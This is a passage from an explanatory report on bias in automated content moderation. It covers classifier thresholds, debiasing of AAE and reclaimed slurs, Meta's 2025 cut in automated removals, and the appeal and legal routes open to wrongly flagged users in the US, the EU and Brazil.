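Some of the groups whose harmless posts are removed are also frequent targets of abuse. ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, surveys a nationally representative sample of adults each year about their experiences on social media. In the 2024 survey, *Online Hate and Harassment*, LGBTQ people were the most harassed minority, followed by Black and Muslim Americans, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hate and harassment proliferates through social media, ADL survey finds*. Among Muslims, 47% had experienced harassment online. Simply making moderation more lenient would protect these groups' own posts but leave up more of the abuse aimed at them.

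### Raising the threshold

A company can quickly reduce wrongful removals by raising its removal threshold. These invented figures show what might happen to 10,000 posts that mention gay people, of which 9,000 are harmless and 1,000 are abusive.

| Threshold | Harmless posts removed | Abusive posts left up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 900 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| 0.80 | 270 (3%) | 300 (30%) |
| 0.95 | 45 (0.5%) | 600 (60%) |

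Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 leaves up 630 more harmless posts and 200 more abusive ones. Raising it again to 0.95 leaves up only 225 more harmless posts but 300 more abusive ones. The second step is a worse trade-off because posts with higher scores are more likely to be abusive.

The company could raise the threshold only for posts that mention gay people, until their false positive rate matched that of other posts. But then all the extra abuse it let through would be in posts that mention gay people. To reduce both kinds of error, the company needs a classifier that is better at telling harmless posts from abuse, or more information about each post.

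The trade-off is worse on a real platform, where abuse is much rarer than in this example. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all posted on 21 September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful. In 100,000 such tweets, a tool that caught 90% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 261 tweets correctly and 997 wrongly.

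None of the tested classifiers could catch most of the hate with high precision at any threshold. GPT-5.1, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced, caught a lot of hate but had very low precision. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were rude or aggressive but didn't attack a protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores.

### Which errors should be equal?

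A company that wants to treat groups equally also has to decide what to equalise. Even if a tool has the same error rates for two groups, its precision will differ when, as in the earlier example, 2% of one group's posts and 4% of the other's break the rules. The formula for precision shows why:

Precision = (V × C) ÷ (V × C + (1 − V) × F)

If a moderation tool catches the same share of violations in two groups and wrongly flags the same share of their harmless posts, its precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) must be higher for the group whose posts break the rules more often. The only exception is a tool that never flags a harmless post. Otherwise, the company can make precision equal only by making the catch rate or the false positive rate unequal.

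| What the company equalises | Harmless posts wrongly flagged (2% group, 4% group) | Violations caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both error rates | 1%, 1% | 90%, 90% | 65%, 79% |
| Precision, with fewer wrong flags in the 2% group | 0.5%, 1% | 90%, 90% | 79%, 79% |
| Precision, with fewer violations caught in the 4% group | 1%, 1% | 90%, 44% | 65%, 65% |

In the second row, a person who has broken no rule is twice as likely to lose a post if she belongs to the 4% group. In the third row, the tool misses more than half of that group's violations. Even with equal error rates, the tool flags 278 of every 10,000 posts from the 2% group and 456 from the 4% group, so it has a disparate impact even though a harmless post is equally likely to be flagged in both groups.

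The violation rates may be wrong, because they depend on annotators' labels. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, counted the labels in two tweet collections from the dialect studies. In the Founta collection, annotators had labelled 84% of AAE tweets toxic, compared with 26% of tweets in standard English. In the Davidson collection, the figures were 98% and 80%. If annotators misread many of the AAE tweets, a company that equalises error rates against their labels will preserve those mistakes.

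### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

Researchers have tried, without paying for new labels, to stop classifiers from using dialect as a sign of toxicity. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared several such methods on the Founta collection.

One method trains the main classifier together with a simpler model that is given only the estimated dialect of each tweet. The simpler model learns the association between dialect and the labels, so the main classifier gains little by learning it too. The researchers then discard the simpler model. Another method trains the classifier on only the third of the tweets that were hardest for an earlier model to classify, on the theory that a model can get the easy ones right through shortcuts.

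Zhou and colleagues also tried changing the labels. They took AAE tweets that had been labelled toxic and used GPT-3 to translate them into the English associated with white Americans. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 tweets, or 12% of the AAE tweets that had been labelled toxic.

They measured false positives on labelled AAE tweets, then ran each classifier on 12,000 unlabelled tweets by people who had reported their race.

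| Training method | Harmless AAE tweets wrongly flagged | Black users' tweets flagged | White users' tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.7 |
| With a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.7 |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.8 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.5 |

Training on the hardest tweets reduced false positives without lowering overall performance, but the ratio between Black and white users got slightly worse. Correcting the labels did better on both measures, although it changed only a small share of them. It lowered F1 from 92.3 to 91.6, and even that loss may not be real, since the test labels contained the same bias. The correction was crude. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84% on average. The researchers warn against using the method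 on a real platform, partly because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE, and recommend hiring AAE speakers to label tweets instead.

Making a classifier ignore particular words had a clearer downside. When Zhou and colleagues discouraged theirs from relying on a list of swear words, slurs and identity terms, it wrongly flagged 45% of harmless tweets with ordinary swear words, down from 65%. But overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%. F1 on tweets with swear words also fell, even though there were fewer false alarms, so the classifier must have missed more of the toxic ones.

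Halevy and colleagues used a separate classifier for AAE. A general classifier first classifies every tweet. If it flags one, a dialect model estimates whether the tweet is in AAE, and if so, the AAE classifier determines the final label. The team trained the AAE classifier on a large number of unlabelled AAE tweets, then on the labelled ones.

On the Founta collection, this cut false positives for AAE from 22.9% to 18.3% without changing overall F1, but the test set had only about 17 AAE tweets labelled harmless, so the improvement amounts to less than one tweet. On hate speech labels combined from three collections, false positives for AAE fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the share of AAE tweets labelled hateful that the system missed rose from 52% to 80%. Some of these misses may have been correct decisions about mislabelled tweets, but others could be real abuse.

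The team's review of individual errors found both bad labels and real abuse that the system had let through. In one run, the system disagreed with the labels on 17 tweets that the dialect model had classed as AAE, and the team blamed bad labels for six of these. Two others were insults aimed at Black people, one of which told Haitians to kill themselves. The general classifier had flagged both, but the dialect model mistook them for AAE and the second classifier let them through, perhaps because its training data included few attacks on Black people. A stricter cutoff for what counts as AAE would have prevented these two errors, but would also have sent fewer real AAE tweets to the second classifier.

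*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a newer method for language models that needs no retraining. The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of tweets, in AAE and standard English, through each model and averaged the difference in its internal activity. They added a small amount of this difference at four of the model's layers while it ran. This made the models more likely to continue AAE text in AAE. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative, with little harm to the models' standard English. But a model that writes AAE more readily may still judge an AAE post harshly, so the method needs a separate test on moderation.

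### Choosing whose judgement counts

If biased labels are the main problem, a company can change how it combines them. *Jury Learning* (2022) trains a model on each annotator's labels instead of the majority's, so that it can predict how a particular annotator would judge a new post. The company chooses the makeup of a jury, for example by reserving half the seats for LGBTQ annotators, and the jurors' predicted votes determine the result. The company can later change the jury without paying for new labels.

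Suppose the model predicts that 60% of LGBTQ annotators and 15% of other annotators would call a post with a reclaimed slur harmless. A 12-seat jury with one LGBTQ member would cast an average of 2.3 votes for "harmless", and one with six LGBTQ members would cast 4.5. The jury would need ten LGBTQ members for the average to exceed six, which is half the votes. Adding a few seats for a minority may leave the result unchanged, as it can in an ordinary majority vote. But a company would have to choose the jury's makeup explicitly, and so say whose view it had adopted.

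A new jury can make a tool stricter with some posts and more lenient with others, which a higher threshold can't do. But a jury that is good at judging posts about its own group may be bad at judging those about another, so a site might need different juries for different subjects. When members of a community disagree, as the annotators of reclaimed slurs did, the verdict may depend on which members the site chooses.

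### Who is speaking, and to whom?

Even with better labels, software can't tell from the text alone whether a post is friendly or hostile when the wording would be the same either way. It needs information about the conversation or the speaker, which also changed how annotators judged AAE tweets.

The thread is the less intrusive source. It can show that someone is quoting an insult to answer it, or that two people exchanging slurs are friends. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers wrongly flagged tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, as well as some whose meaning depended on context, and the thread might help prevent such errors. But the first post in a conversation has no thread, and software that checks posts at upload can't use later replies.

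Using the speaker's identity is riskier. A platform could guess it from names, photographs and past posts. Suppose 500 of 10,000 users are gay, and the software guesses correctly for 90% of both gay and straight users. It would label 450 gay users and 950 straight users as gay, so about two-thirds of those labels would be wrong. The platform would also hold a list containing most of its gay users, which could endanger them in countries that punish homosexuality.

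A platform could ask users about their identity instead of guessing it. But someone who wants to insult gay people can claim to be gay, and the people with the most to fear from disclosure are the least likely to answer. If declaring an identity exempted users from a rule against slurs, abusers would have a strong reason to lie. A platform could limit the damage by treating the declaration as one piece of evidence alongside the thread and the account's history.

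The benefit may not justify these risks. In Dorn and colleagues' tests on reclaimed slurs, giving language models the author's identity helped less than giving them worked examples, which require no personal data.

### Rules written by users

A company could also ask the people affected by a rule to help write it. Rewording a guideline reduced how often people flagged posts about experiences of racism, so wording can matter even when the software stays the same. Clearer rules might also prevent some violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a short course that users could take to erase a first minor violation. Nearly half of respondents said they hadn't known about the rule they broke.

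The most prominent recent experiment in community moderation deals with misleading posts, not hate speech. In early 2025, Meta began testing Community Notes, a system that lets users in the United States write and rate short notes adding context to posts. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) presents such systems as a more democratic alternative to AI tools and central review, and argues for combining users' contributions with expertise and better technology.

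A note leaves the post online, so a mistaken note harms the poster less than a wrongful removal. But a note under a slur does little for the person insulted. Letting users write hate speech rules would also raise the problem of the majority vote again. Most members of a large forum might see no reason to allow a reclaimed slur or to ban an insult that is never aimed at them. A small forum run by the affected group could choose better rules for itself, but those rules wouldn't apply to the rest of the platform.

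### Software that ranks, people who decide

A platform can also use its classifier to rank posts for human review instead of removing them automatically. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers that were poor at deciding which tweets were hateful were much better at ranking them. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Reviewers who start at the top of the list can find much of the hate and correct the classifier's mistakes.

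This requires enough reviewers. Five months after the tweets appeared, 80% of the hateful ones were still online, and the users who posted them may have deleted some of the rest. Twitter had removed tweets calling for violence no more often than other hateful tweets. In a simulation, as many moderators as Twitter had reported, working from a ranked list, would have prevented only about 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% of this engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

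Those figures measure how much hate reviewers would stop, not whose harmless posts they would remove. If a classifier scores AAE posts too highly, reviewers will see a larger share of harmless AAE posts than of other harmless posts. If they wrongly remove 5% of the harmless posts they see, a group whose harmless posts reach them at twice the rate will lose twice the share of those posts, even if reviewers treat every post alike.

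Tonneau and colleagues suggest that platforms could also make hateful posts less visible instead of removing them. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, in which filtering changed what people saw but not how they behaved. Hiding a post can therefore spare people from reading it, but is unlikely to make users write more politely.

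### Meta's cut in automatic removals

In January 2025 Meta tried less automation on a very large scale. Its filters had looked for every kind of violation, but Mark Zuckerberg said they would now concentrate on illegal and severe ones, and Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. Meta would also require "much higher confidence" before the filters removed anything, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

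Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company reduced mistaken removals. In December 2024, Meta removed millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes, excluding its work against large spam attacks. It then switched off some of the automated systems that made the most errors, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. By the end of March, mistakes in the United States had fallen by half. By the summer, Meta put the fall at more than 75%.

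Meta also removed less hateful content, taking down 3.4 million pieces in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Removals for bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that mistakes fell largely because Meta looked for fewer violations. Arithmetic supports at least part of this. A company that makes 15 mistakes in 100 removals will make 7.5 if it halves its removals without becoming more accurate. Later in 2025, Meta reported that about one in ten removals worldwide was wrong, which is at the low end of its estimate for December 2024. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of removal, but they suggest that much of the improvement came from removing less. The fall in mistakes still matters to the people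 whose harmless posts stayed up, but Meta's figures don't show how many of them were Black, LGBTQ or Muslim.

Meta judges the effect on abuse by prevalence, its estimate of the share of viewed content that breaks its rules. It reported little change for most kinds of violation in early 2025. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose more and kept rising.

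| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More people sharing it, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | Higher, no figure given in the summary | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
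| End of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The prevalence of violent content roughly tripled in 18 months, but the table can't show how much of the rise the cut in automation caused. The reviewers' labelling changed in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta said it would use AI in the measurements it published after March 2026. The best evidence of a link is from spring 2025, when Meta attributed a rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes and then took further steps to limit it. Violent images are also a different problem from abuse aimed at a group.

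Two features of the test could hide a rise in such abuse. Meta narrowed its hateful conduct rule on the same day it announced the cut in automation, so some hostile posts about gay and transgender people stopped counting as violations and would not raise prevalence if they spread. Meta also reported the fall in mistakes for the United States but prevalence for Facebook as a whole. If Americans accounted for a tenth of all views, bullying could have doubled in the United States while the overall figure rose only from 0.065% to about 0.072%.

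The digital rights group EFF argues that real reforms to moderation can serve both free expression and marginalised users, but it condemns the changes that allowed more speech against LGBTQ people. A company could raise its thresholds without changing its rules in this way.

In *More Hate, Fewer Protections*, Sherman, Toledo and Garfield (2025) surveyed 7,032 users for the campaign groups UltraViolet (a women's rights group), All Out and GLAAD. 72% said that harmful content aimed at protected groups had increased since January, 26% said they had been targets themselves, and 77% felt less safe expressing themselves. One respondent described reporting at least ten comments that incited violence against LGBT people, all of which Facebook cleared in under a minute. Such failures matter more when a platform waits for reports before acting.

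The survey can't show how much abuse increased. The organisers recruited people through their own mailing lists and social media accounts, and they acknowledge that the results don't apply to all Meta users. Many respondents had probably heard criticism of the changes before they answered, and one question referred to Meta's "rollbacks". The organisers also had no answers from before January to compare with these. A stronger survey would ask representative samples the same questions before and after a change.

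In early 2026, ADL researchers reported hateful and extremist content to Instagram, including posts by white supremacist networks and sellers of Nazi merchandise. Instagram failed to remove 93% of it, according to The Forward's *Moderation cuts leave most extremist, antisemitic content on Instagram unchecked, ADL finds*. In *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub*, ADL blames the policy changes for a dramatic increase in antisemitism and extremism. The test is good evidence that relying on reports left a lot of this material online, but the 93% figure alone can't show that Instagram did better before 2025. Tonneau and colleagues cite leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021, when it still used its filters broadly.

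Automation can also reduce over-moderation if a company uses it to clear posts. In early 2025, Meta was using language models to remove from review queues posts that the models were highly confident broke no rule. This gives reviewers fewer chances to take down a harmless post by mistake and more time for difficult ones. If the models are wrong, though, reported abuse will stay up without a reviewer seeing it.

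Better software may eventually reduce both kinds of error. Meta says language models helped lower the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, precision stayed at about nine in ten on Facebook and seems to have improved on Instagram. But the precision figures cover all of Meta's rules, so they can't show whether it wrongly removed fewer nude images, such as transgender people's surgery photographs.

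## What can a wrongly flagged user do?

Suppose Meta disables a gay bar's Instagram account for "human exploitation", as it did to several venues in 2026. The owner can appeal to Meta and, depending on the country, may also be able to go to an outside dispute body, a regulator or a court. Some of these routes can get the account back, but they seldom show whether Meta treats gay bars worse than other bars.

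### Appealing to Meta

Ordinary violations can add strikes to a Meta account. Strikes expire after a year, and Meta disables an account that collects too many. But a single violation is enough if Meta considers it grave. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) calls this approach "one and done" and reports that it can apply to threats of violence, child sexual exploitation, high-risk drugs and human exploitation. The bar's owner may therefore lose the account without an earlier warning.

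Instagram has few milder penalties. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its content rules, and only stops them from broadcasting live for a time. This restriction has little effect on a bar that never broadcasts. Meta's explanations are also inconsistent. According to one of its pages, a user may lose the right to post for 30 days after five strikes, but another page lists ten.

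When Meta announced its new AI systems in March 2026, it said people would still decide appeals against disabled accounts, but users' experiences since then have raised doubts about this. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts *New York Times* reporting about Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and rejected her appeal a week later with the message "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

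Meta replied that its older tools, not its new AI, had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. The language models may therefore not have made the original mistakes, but Meta's reply doesn't explain why the appeals process failed to correct them.

Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. Meta could have judged a hacker's post correctly and still punished the wrong person, so reviewing only the post might not have helped her. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the *Times* intervened.

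The Oversight Board argues that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same information through the same automated process. Suppose Meta wrongly disables 100 accounts. If independent reviewers get 10% of these appeals wrong, they will restore 90 accounts, but the software that made the original decisions could repeat all 100 mistakes. A different model might not do much better, since Wang and Song found that language models often get the same sentences wrong. New information could help more, and the Board wants users to be able to explain their appeals in writing, or at least choose a label such as "it's satire".

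Knowing someone at the company still seems to help. For *Disparate Content Moderation*, Appelman (2023) interviewed people from about ten organisations in Europe that work on issues such as LGBTQ rights, sex work and abortion access. They said that whether a challenge to a decision succeeded often depended on contacts inside the platform. In the Oversight Board's case, a journalist was trying to get threats against her removed, and Meta reviewed them only after she complained to employees she knew.

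### The Oversight Board

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's policy recommendations, according to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The bar's owner can't ask the Board to restore the account, because the Board's charter doesn't let it hear users' appeals about whole accounts.

In June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on a disabled account, a pilot case referred by Meta. The account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to disable it. The case shows little about how the Board would handle a wrongful ban, because Meta chose it and the threats were plain.

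The Board used the case to collect other users' complaints. It received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from people who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Some had opened new accounts and lost those too, for evading the first ban. These people chose to write in, so their comments can't show how often Meta makes such mistakes, but they do show that gay bars aren't the only users with these complaints.

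Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued general principles and no formal recommendations. It said that users should be told which rule they broke, whether software was used in the decision and whether a government had requested it. Meta welcomed the Board's ruling, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases.

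Those recommendations could matter more than any single ruling, but Meta doesn't have to follow them. Meta says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That figure includes changes Meta has only promised to consider. For example, the Board asked for a nudity policy that doesn't discriminate by sex, but Meta still had a separate rule for female nipples as of November 2026.

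The Oversight Board is also studying language models as moderators. In October 2026 its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* asked the public how these systems compare with older ones, how to prevent bias, when a person should review a decision, and how to design appeals and audits. Unlike outside researchers, the Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It has not yet published the resulting report, so it's unclear whether the report will include error rates for different groups.

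### Suing in the United States

If the bar is in San Francisco, its owner will probably lose a lawsuit against Instagram. The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech, but Instagram belongs to a private company. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court ruled that YouTube does not become part of the government by opening its site to the public.

Platforms also have First Amendment rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts in its main feeds under its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. This makes it hard for a state to require neutral moderation. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the same protection would apply if a company let a language model decide what was hateful. The Court did not settle that question.

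Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, also protects platforms. One part bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Courts have often applied this to removals as well as to posts that stay up, because publishers decide both what to print and what to leave out. Another part protects a site that in good faith restricts material it considers objectionable. In 2015 a federal judge relied on Section 230 to dismiss a discrimination claim by Sikhs for Justice, a group whose page Facebook had blocked in India.

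LGBTQ creators ran into both obstacles in *Divino Group v. Google*, filed in 2019. They said YouTube limited advertising on their videos and hid some of them in Restricted Mode, a setting that schools and libraries use to filter out mature material. In January 2021 a judge dismissed their First Amendment claim because Google is a private company, and held that Section 230 blocked their claims under California law, including one under the state's ban on discrimination by businesses. Later versions of the suit also failed. The court never decided whether YouTube's software treated LGBTQ videos worse than others.

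In *Newman v. Google*, filed in 2020, Black creators relied partly on an 1866 civil rights law that gives people of every race the same right to make and enforce contracts. The law forbids intentional discrimination but not disparate impact alone. As evidence, the creators compared their own videos that YouTube had restricted with unrestricted videos by white creators. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the case in 2023, finding that these comparisons did not make it plausible that race was the reason for the restrictions.

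Such a list can't show whether YouTube wrongly restricts one group's videos more often than another's. Suppose Black creators and white creators each upload 1,000 harmless videos, and YouTube wrongly restricts 2% from each group. The Black creators could put their 20 restricted videos beside 20 of the white creators' 980 unrestricted ones. The list would look like discrimination even though the error rates were equal, and it would look much the same if the rates were very unequal.

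Better evidence would require YouTube's records. An American plaintiff can usually demand a company's records only after the judge has allowed the case to proceed, and to get that far she needs facts that make discrimination plausible. If she suspects a biased classifier, those facts may be only in the records she can't yet demand. Outside tests could help supply them, though a judge might reasonably ask whether results from a public tool apply to the software YouTube uses.

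### Complaining in the European Union

A wrongly flagged user in the EU, such as a bar in Berlin, has stronger rights under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023 and for most others in February 2024.

| Duty under the DSA | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons | The rule, the facts, any use of automation, and how to appeal | Covers one decision at a time |
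| Hear complaints | A free appeal, open for at least six months, that software alone may not decide | The platform reviews its own decision |
| Take part in outside disputes | Review by a certified independent body, at little or no cost to the user | The body's decision isn't binding |
| Assess risks (largest platforms) | Yearly reports on risks to rights, including freedom from discrimination | The platform makes the assessment, though outside auditors check compliance |
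| Open data to researchers (largest platforms) | Access to public data, and to internal data for approved projects | A platform can share only what it holds |

The ban on deciding complaints by software alone directly addresses what Hanson and others describe. But the law is open to dispute about how much a person must do. An employee who approves a model's suggested answer in a few seconds has taken part in the decision, but people checking a model's work tend to accept any plausible suggestion.

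The European Commission reports that users won 30% of these appeals, reversing about 50 million decisions. That figure doesn't show whether gay or Muslim users won as often as others, and even equal success rates would not prove equal treatment. If Meta wrongly disabled the accounts of 20 out of 1,000 gay bars and four out of 1,000 straight bars, then restored half of each, ten gay bars and two straight ones would still be offline.

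Courts can enforce the duty to give reasons. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had not properly explained a restriction on the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher. X had made his account harder to find after he posted a link about a European proposal on child abuse images. The ruling is useful because demotion is hard for users to detect, though Mekić had to discover that something was wrong before he could sue.

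In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram had broken the Digital Services Act, partly because their appeals didn't seem to let users explain their case or attach evidence. Meta's Oversight Board asked for much the same improvement eight months later. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

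Appelman points out that the DSA doesn't explicitly recognise that moderation can harm some groups more than others. She thinks two parts of the law could help address this: the risk assessments and a clause that requires platforms to consider fundamental rights when they enforce their rules. Her interviews predate the law's enforcement, and she notes that they included no Muslim, migrant or anti-racist organisations. But one of her findings applies to any complaints system. People the law has treated badly, such as sex workers, may have good reasons to avoid formal procedures, so a right to complain helps them less.

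Access to internal data could do more to expose bias than individual complaints. An approved researcher could ask Meta for the records behind its suspensions of gay and straight nightclubs in Europe and compare them. That approach doesn't work for private users, because Meta may not know which group they belong to.

### A court demands an explanation in Brazil

A case in Brazil's electoral court in October 2026 shows how quickly a judge can demand information from a platform. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's re-election campaign had accused Meta of restricting his posts. On 10 October, a judge gave Meta 48 hours to say whether it had limited the posts' distribution or left them out of recommendations, according to *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula* (Richter, 2026). The judge reasoned that only Meta controlled the distribution systems and the moderation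 records. YouTube had the same control in the lawsuit brought by Black creators, but the creators had to produce their evidence first.

Meta blamed technical faults and said that many of them had also affected other countries or accounts. On 19 October the court gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it was ensuring equal treatment, or face a fine of one million reais (about $200,000) a day, as La Nación's *Justicia electoral de Brasil exige a Meta probar trato equitativo* reports. The next day Jornal de Brasília's *Campanha de Lula recorre ao TSE para acusar Meta de descumprir ordem* (2026) reported that Lula's party had complained that Meta was not obeying the order.

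The court widened its questions on 23 October, two days before the final vote. It gave Meta and X 24 hours to provide information about their use of AI, criteria for distributing posts, advertising and automatic translation (Mendes, 2026, *X e Meta têm 24h para esclarecer ao TSE suposto favorecimento*). *TSE dá 24h para que Meta e X expliquem envio de material* (iG, 2026) reports that the judge also ordered a human review of a video removed from Instagram.

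An ordinary user could not expect this treatment. Lula had a campaign's lawyers, a specialised court and an imminent election. The comparison in his case was also easier to make, because it involved two named candidates whose accounts were known. A court comparing the treatment of Black and white users would first have to find out which users were Black and which were white.

### Measuring bias without keeping a list

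All these routes are better at correcting single errors than at proving bias. Proving bias requires data on each group, which platforms rarely collect or publish. The Oversight Board asks companies to report how many accounts they disable under each rule, in a form that can be broken down by region and language. Those figures would help to reveal a problem like the one with Arabic posts in 2021, but they would be of little use for detecting bias against Black or gay users who write in the same language as their neighbours.

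There is a good case against asking all users about their race, religion or sexuality. The answers could leak, a government could demand them, or the company could use them for other purposes. In 2016 ProPublica found that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity", a category Facebook had inferred from their activity. European data protection law generally forbids companies from processing information about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation without a specific justification, such as explicit consent.

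A company that doesn't record users' race can still discriminate. The advertising software that Sweeney studied didn't need data on anyone's race to show more ads suggesting an arrest record beside Black-identifying names. Without such data, a company may be unable to detect the disparity.

Meta has tried to measure racial disparities in the United States without storing each user's race. In 2022 it began inviting some American Instagram users to state their race in a survey run by the polling company YouGov. Software encrypted each answer and split it among outside research institutions, so that no single institution could read it.

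In a simplified version of splitting an answer, "Black" counts as 1 and any other answer as 0. Each person's answer is split into two random numbers from 0 to 99 and a third that makes the total equal the answer, ignoring hundreds. Each institution receives one of these numbers for each person.

| Wrongly suspended user | Answer | Institution A | Institution B | Institution C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
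| First | 1 | 37 | 85 | 79 |
| Second | 0 | 62 | 11 | 27 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | 48 | 48 |
| Total, ignoring hundreds | 2 | 4 | 44 | 54 |

Each institution sees what look like random numbers. But if each publishes only its total, anyone can add 4, 44 and 54 to get 102, and learn that two of the three users are Black. Repeating this for users who broke no rule and kept their accounts would provide the remaining data needed to calculate the false positive rate. In practice the groups must be much larger, because a total for three people could easily reveal someone's race. Adding a little random noise to the totals protects users further.

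The method can't fix a poor sample. If people who distrust Meta are more likely to refuse the survey and more likely to have lost an account, the results will understate the problem. Small groups, such as Black transgender users, may also provide too few answers for a reliable estimate.

Meta has also used a statistical method that estimates race from a person's surname and neighbourhood. With invented figures, suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a given postcode:

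P(Black | surname, postcode) = (0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.67

Adding up such probabilities over many people can give a useful estimate for a group, even though the guess about any one person is often wrong. The estimates can mislead if moderation affects Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods differently from Black people elsewhere. A surname and a postcode also give almost no information about whether someone is gay or disabled.

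Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing ads, Meta agreed to build a system that would reduce differences, by sex and estimated race, between the people eligible to see an ad and those who saw it. An outside reviewer checked whether Meta met the targets. The settlement did not cover moderation, so it did not require Meta to produce similar figures for the posts it removes or the accounts it disables.
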